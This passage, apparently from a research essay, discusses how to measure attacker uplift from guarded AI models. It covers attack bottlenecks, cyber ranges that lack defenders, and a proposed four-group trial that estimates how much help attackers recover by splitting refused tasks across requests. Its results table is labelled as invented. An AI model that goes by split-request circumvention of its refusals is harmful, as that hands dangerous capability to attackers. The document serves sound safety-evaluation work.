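The method looks more reliable for ranking models than for estimating the size of the threat. Gemini 2.5's answers helped more than GPT-5's with every open model that Brown and colleagues tried, but the size of the uplift varied widely among them. It is unknown whether people would produce the same ranking, and finding out would take a study in which people and weak models attempt the same tasks with help from the same guarded models.

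### What was holding the attacker back

Help with one part of an attack matters little if a different part is the obstacle. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and a person succeeds at each of the first three 80% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time. The whole attack then works 5% of the time. Help that makes one of the easier stages certain brings this to 6%, while help that raises the hard stage to 50% brings it to 26%. In a study that counts completed parts, the first kind of help would count as a success even though it barely changes how often the whole attack works.

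The human studies show signs of this. Hong and colleagues' participants gained on nearly every intermediate step but not on the final result. Wan and colleagues noticed that novices sped up only on phases that would not have taken them much longer without help.

Skilled attackers may be limited by time, in which case help with routine work would let them attack more targets. The strongest agents in Tang and colleagues' competition outscored most human teams in about a fifth of the running time. Success rates on a fixed list of tasks don't measure time saved, so they may understate what a capable group gets from split requests.

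### Whether anyone intervenes

Most experiments let each attempt run to completion, with no provider monitoring the user's history. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model can succeed without avoiding detection. Success rates from these tests are therefore higher than they would be against a well-defended target, by an amount that nobody has measured.

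*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the chance that an attack is stopped. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and specialists graded them without knowing which writers had used a model. One panel judged the science, and another estimated how likely the authorities were to stop the plot at each stage. A cyber study could measure detection more directly by running ordinary security software on the cyber range and recording what it catches.

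### The trial nobody has run

A trial of recovered help would need four groups, all with the internet and the strongest willing open-weight model:

- **Free tools:** participants have nothing else.
- **Refused access:** they also have the guarded model, but once it refuses a task it gives no further help with that task.
- **Split access:** they have the guarded model and may divide the work however they choose.
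- **Unrestricted access:** they have the willing version of the same model, which the developer would have to supply.

The attacker uplift is the split group's lead over the free-tools group. The recovered share is calculated from the three groups other than the free-tools group. A fifth group, given software that divides tasks for them, would show whether novices struggle more with splitting the task or with assembling the results.

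A cyber trial could recruit one band of novices and another with a few years' experience, much as Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of training for their participants. It should assign people at random within each band and, like Hong and colleagues, train everyone to use the models beforehand. It should not rely on comparing the same people before and after they get a model. Gupta and colleagues did this with one group but had no group that revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work.

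The tasks should be new, take several stages and run in a sealed network with working defences. Some should pass Brown and colleagues' filters, and others should come unfiltered from attackers' logs. The main outcome would be whether the attack succeeds, as checked by a program. Secondary outcomes would be the furthest stage reached, the time taken and whether the attack was detected. The researchers would decide before the trial how large a difference counts as serious.

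These invented results show how to read the main outcomes:

| Free tools | Refused access | Split access | Unrestricted access | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 50% | High recovery: splitting wins back 83% of what refusals withhold |
| 20% | 20% | 22% | 50% | Low recovery: 7%, so refusals hold for most people |
| 48% | 48% | 49% | 50% | Free tools are enough, and refusals withhold almost nothing |
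| 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | Something other than access to a model holds people back |

The recovered share means little in the last two rows, where refusals withhold almost nothing. The RAND trial's results on its harder challenges resemble the last row, but the trial had no group with unrestricted access to confirm this.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% between two groups, the trial would need about 135 people in each of its four groups, or 540 in all, more than three times the size of the RAND trial. Even then, the 95% interval for the recovered share would run from about 46% to beyond 100% in the first row, and from below zero to about 38% in the second. The trial could distinguish high recovery from low, but not 60% from 80%.

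The free tools would also change while the trial ran. The RAND trial's five-month length falls within AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. If the researchers kept the tasks secret, they could rerun them with each new open model and see when the free-tools group's results had gone out of date.
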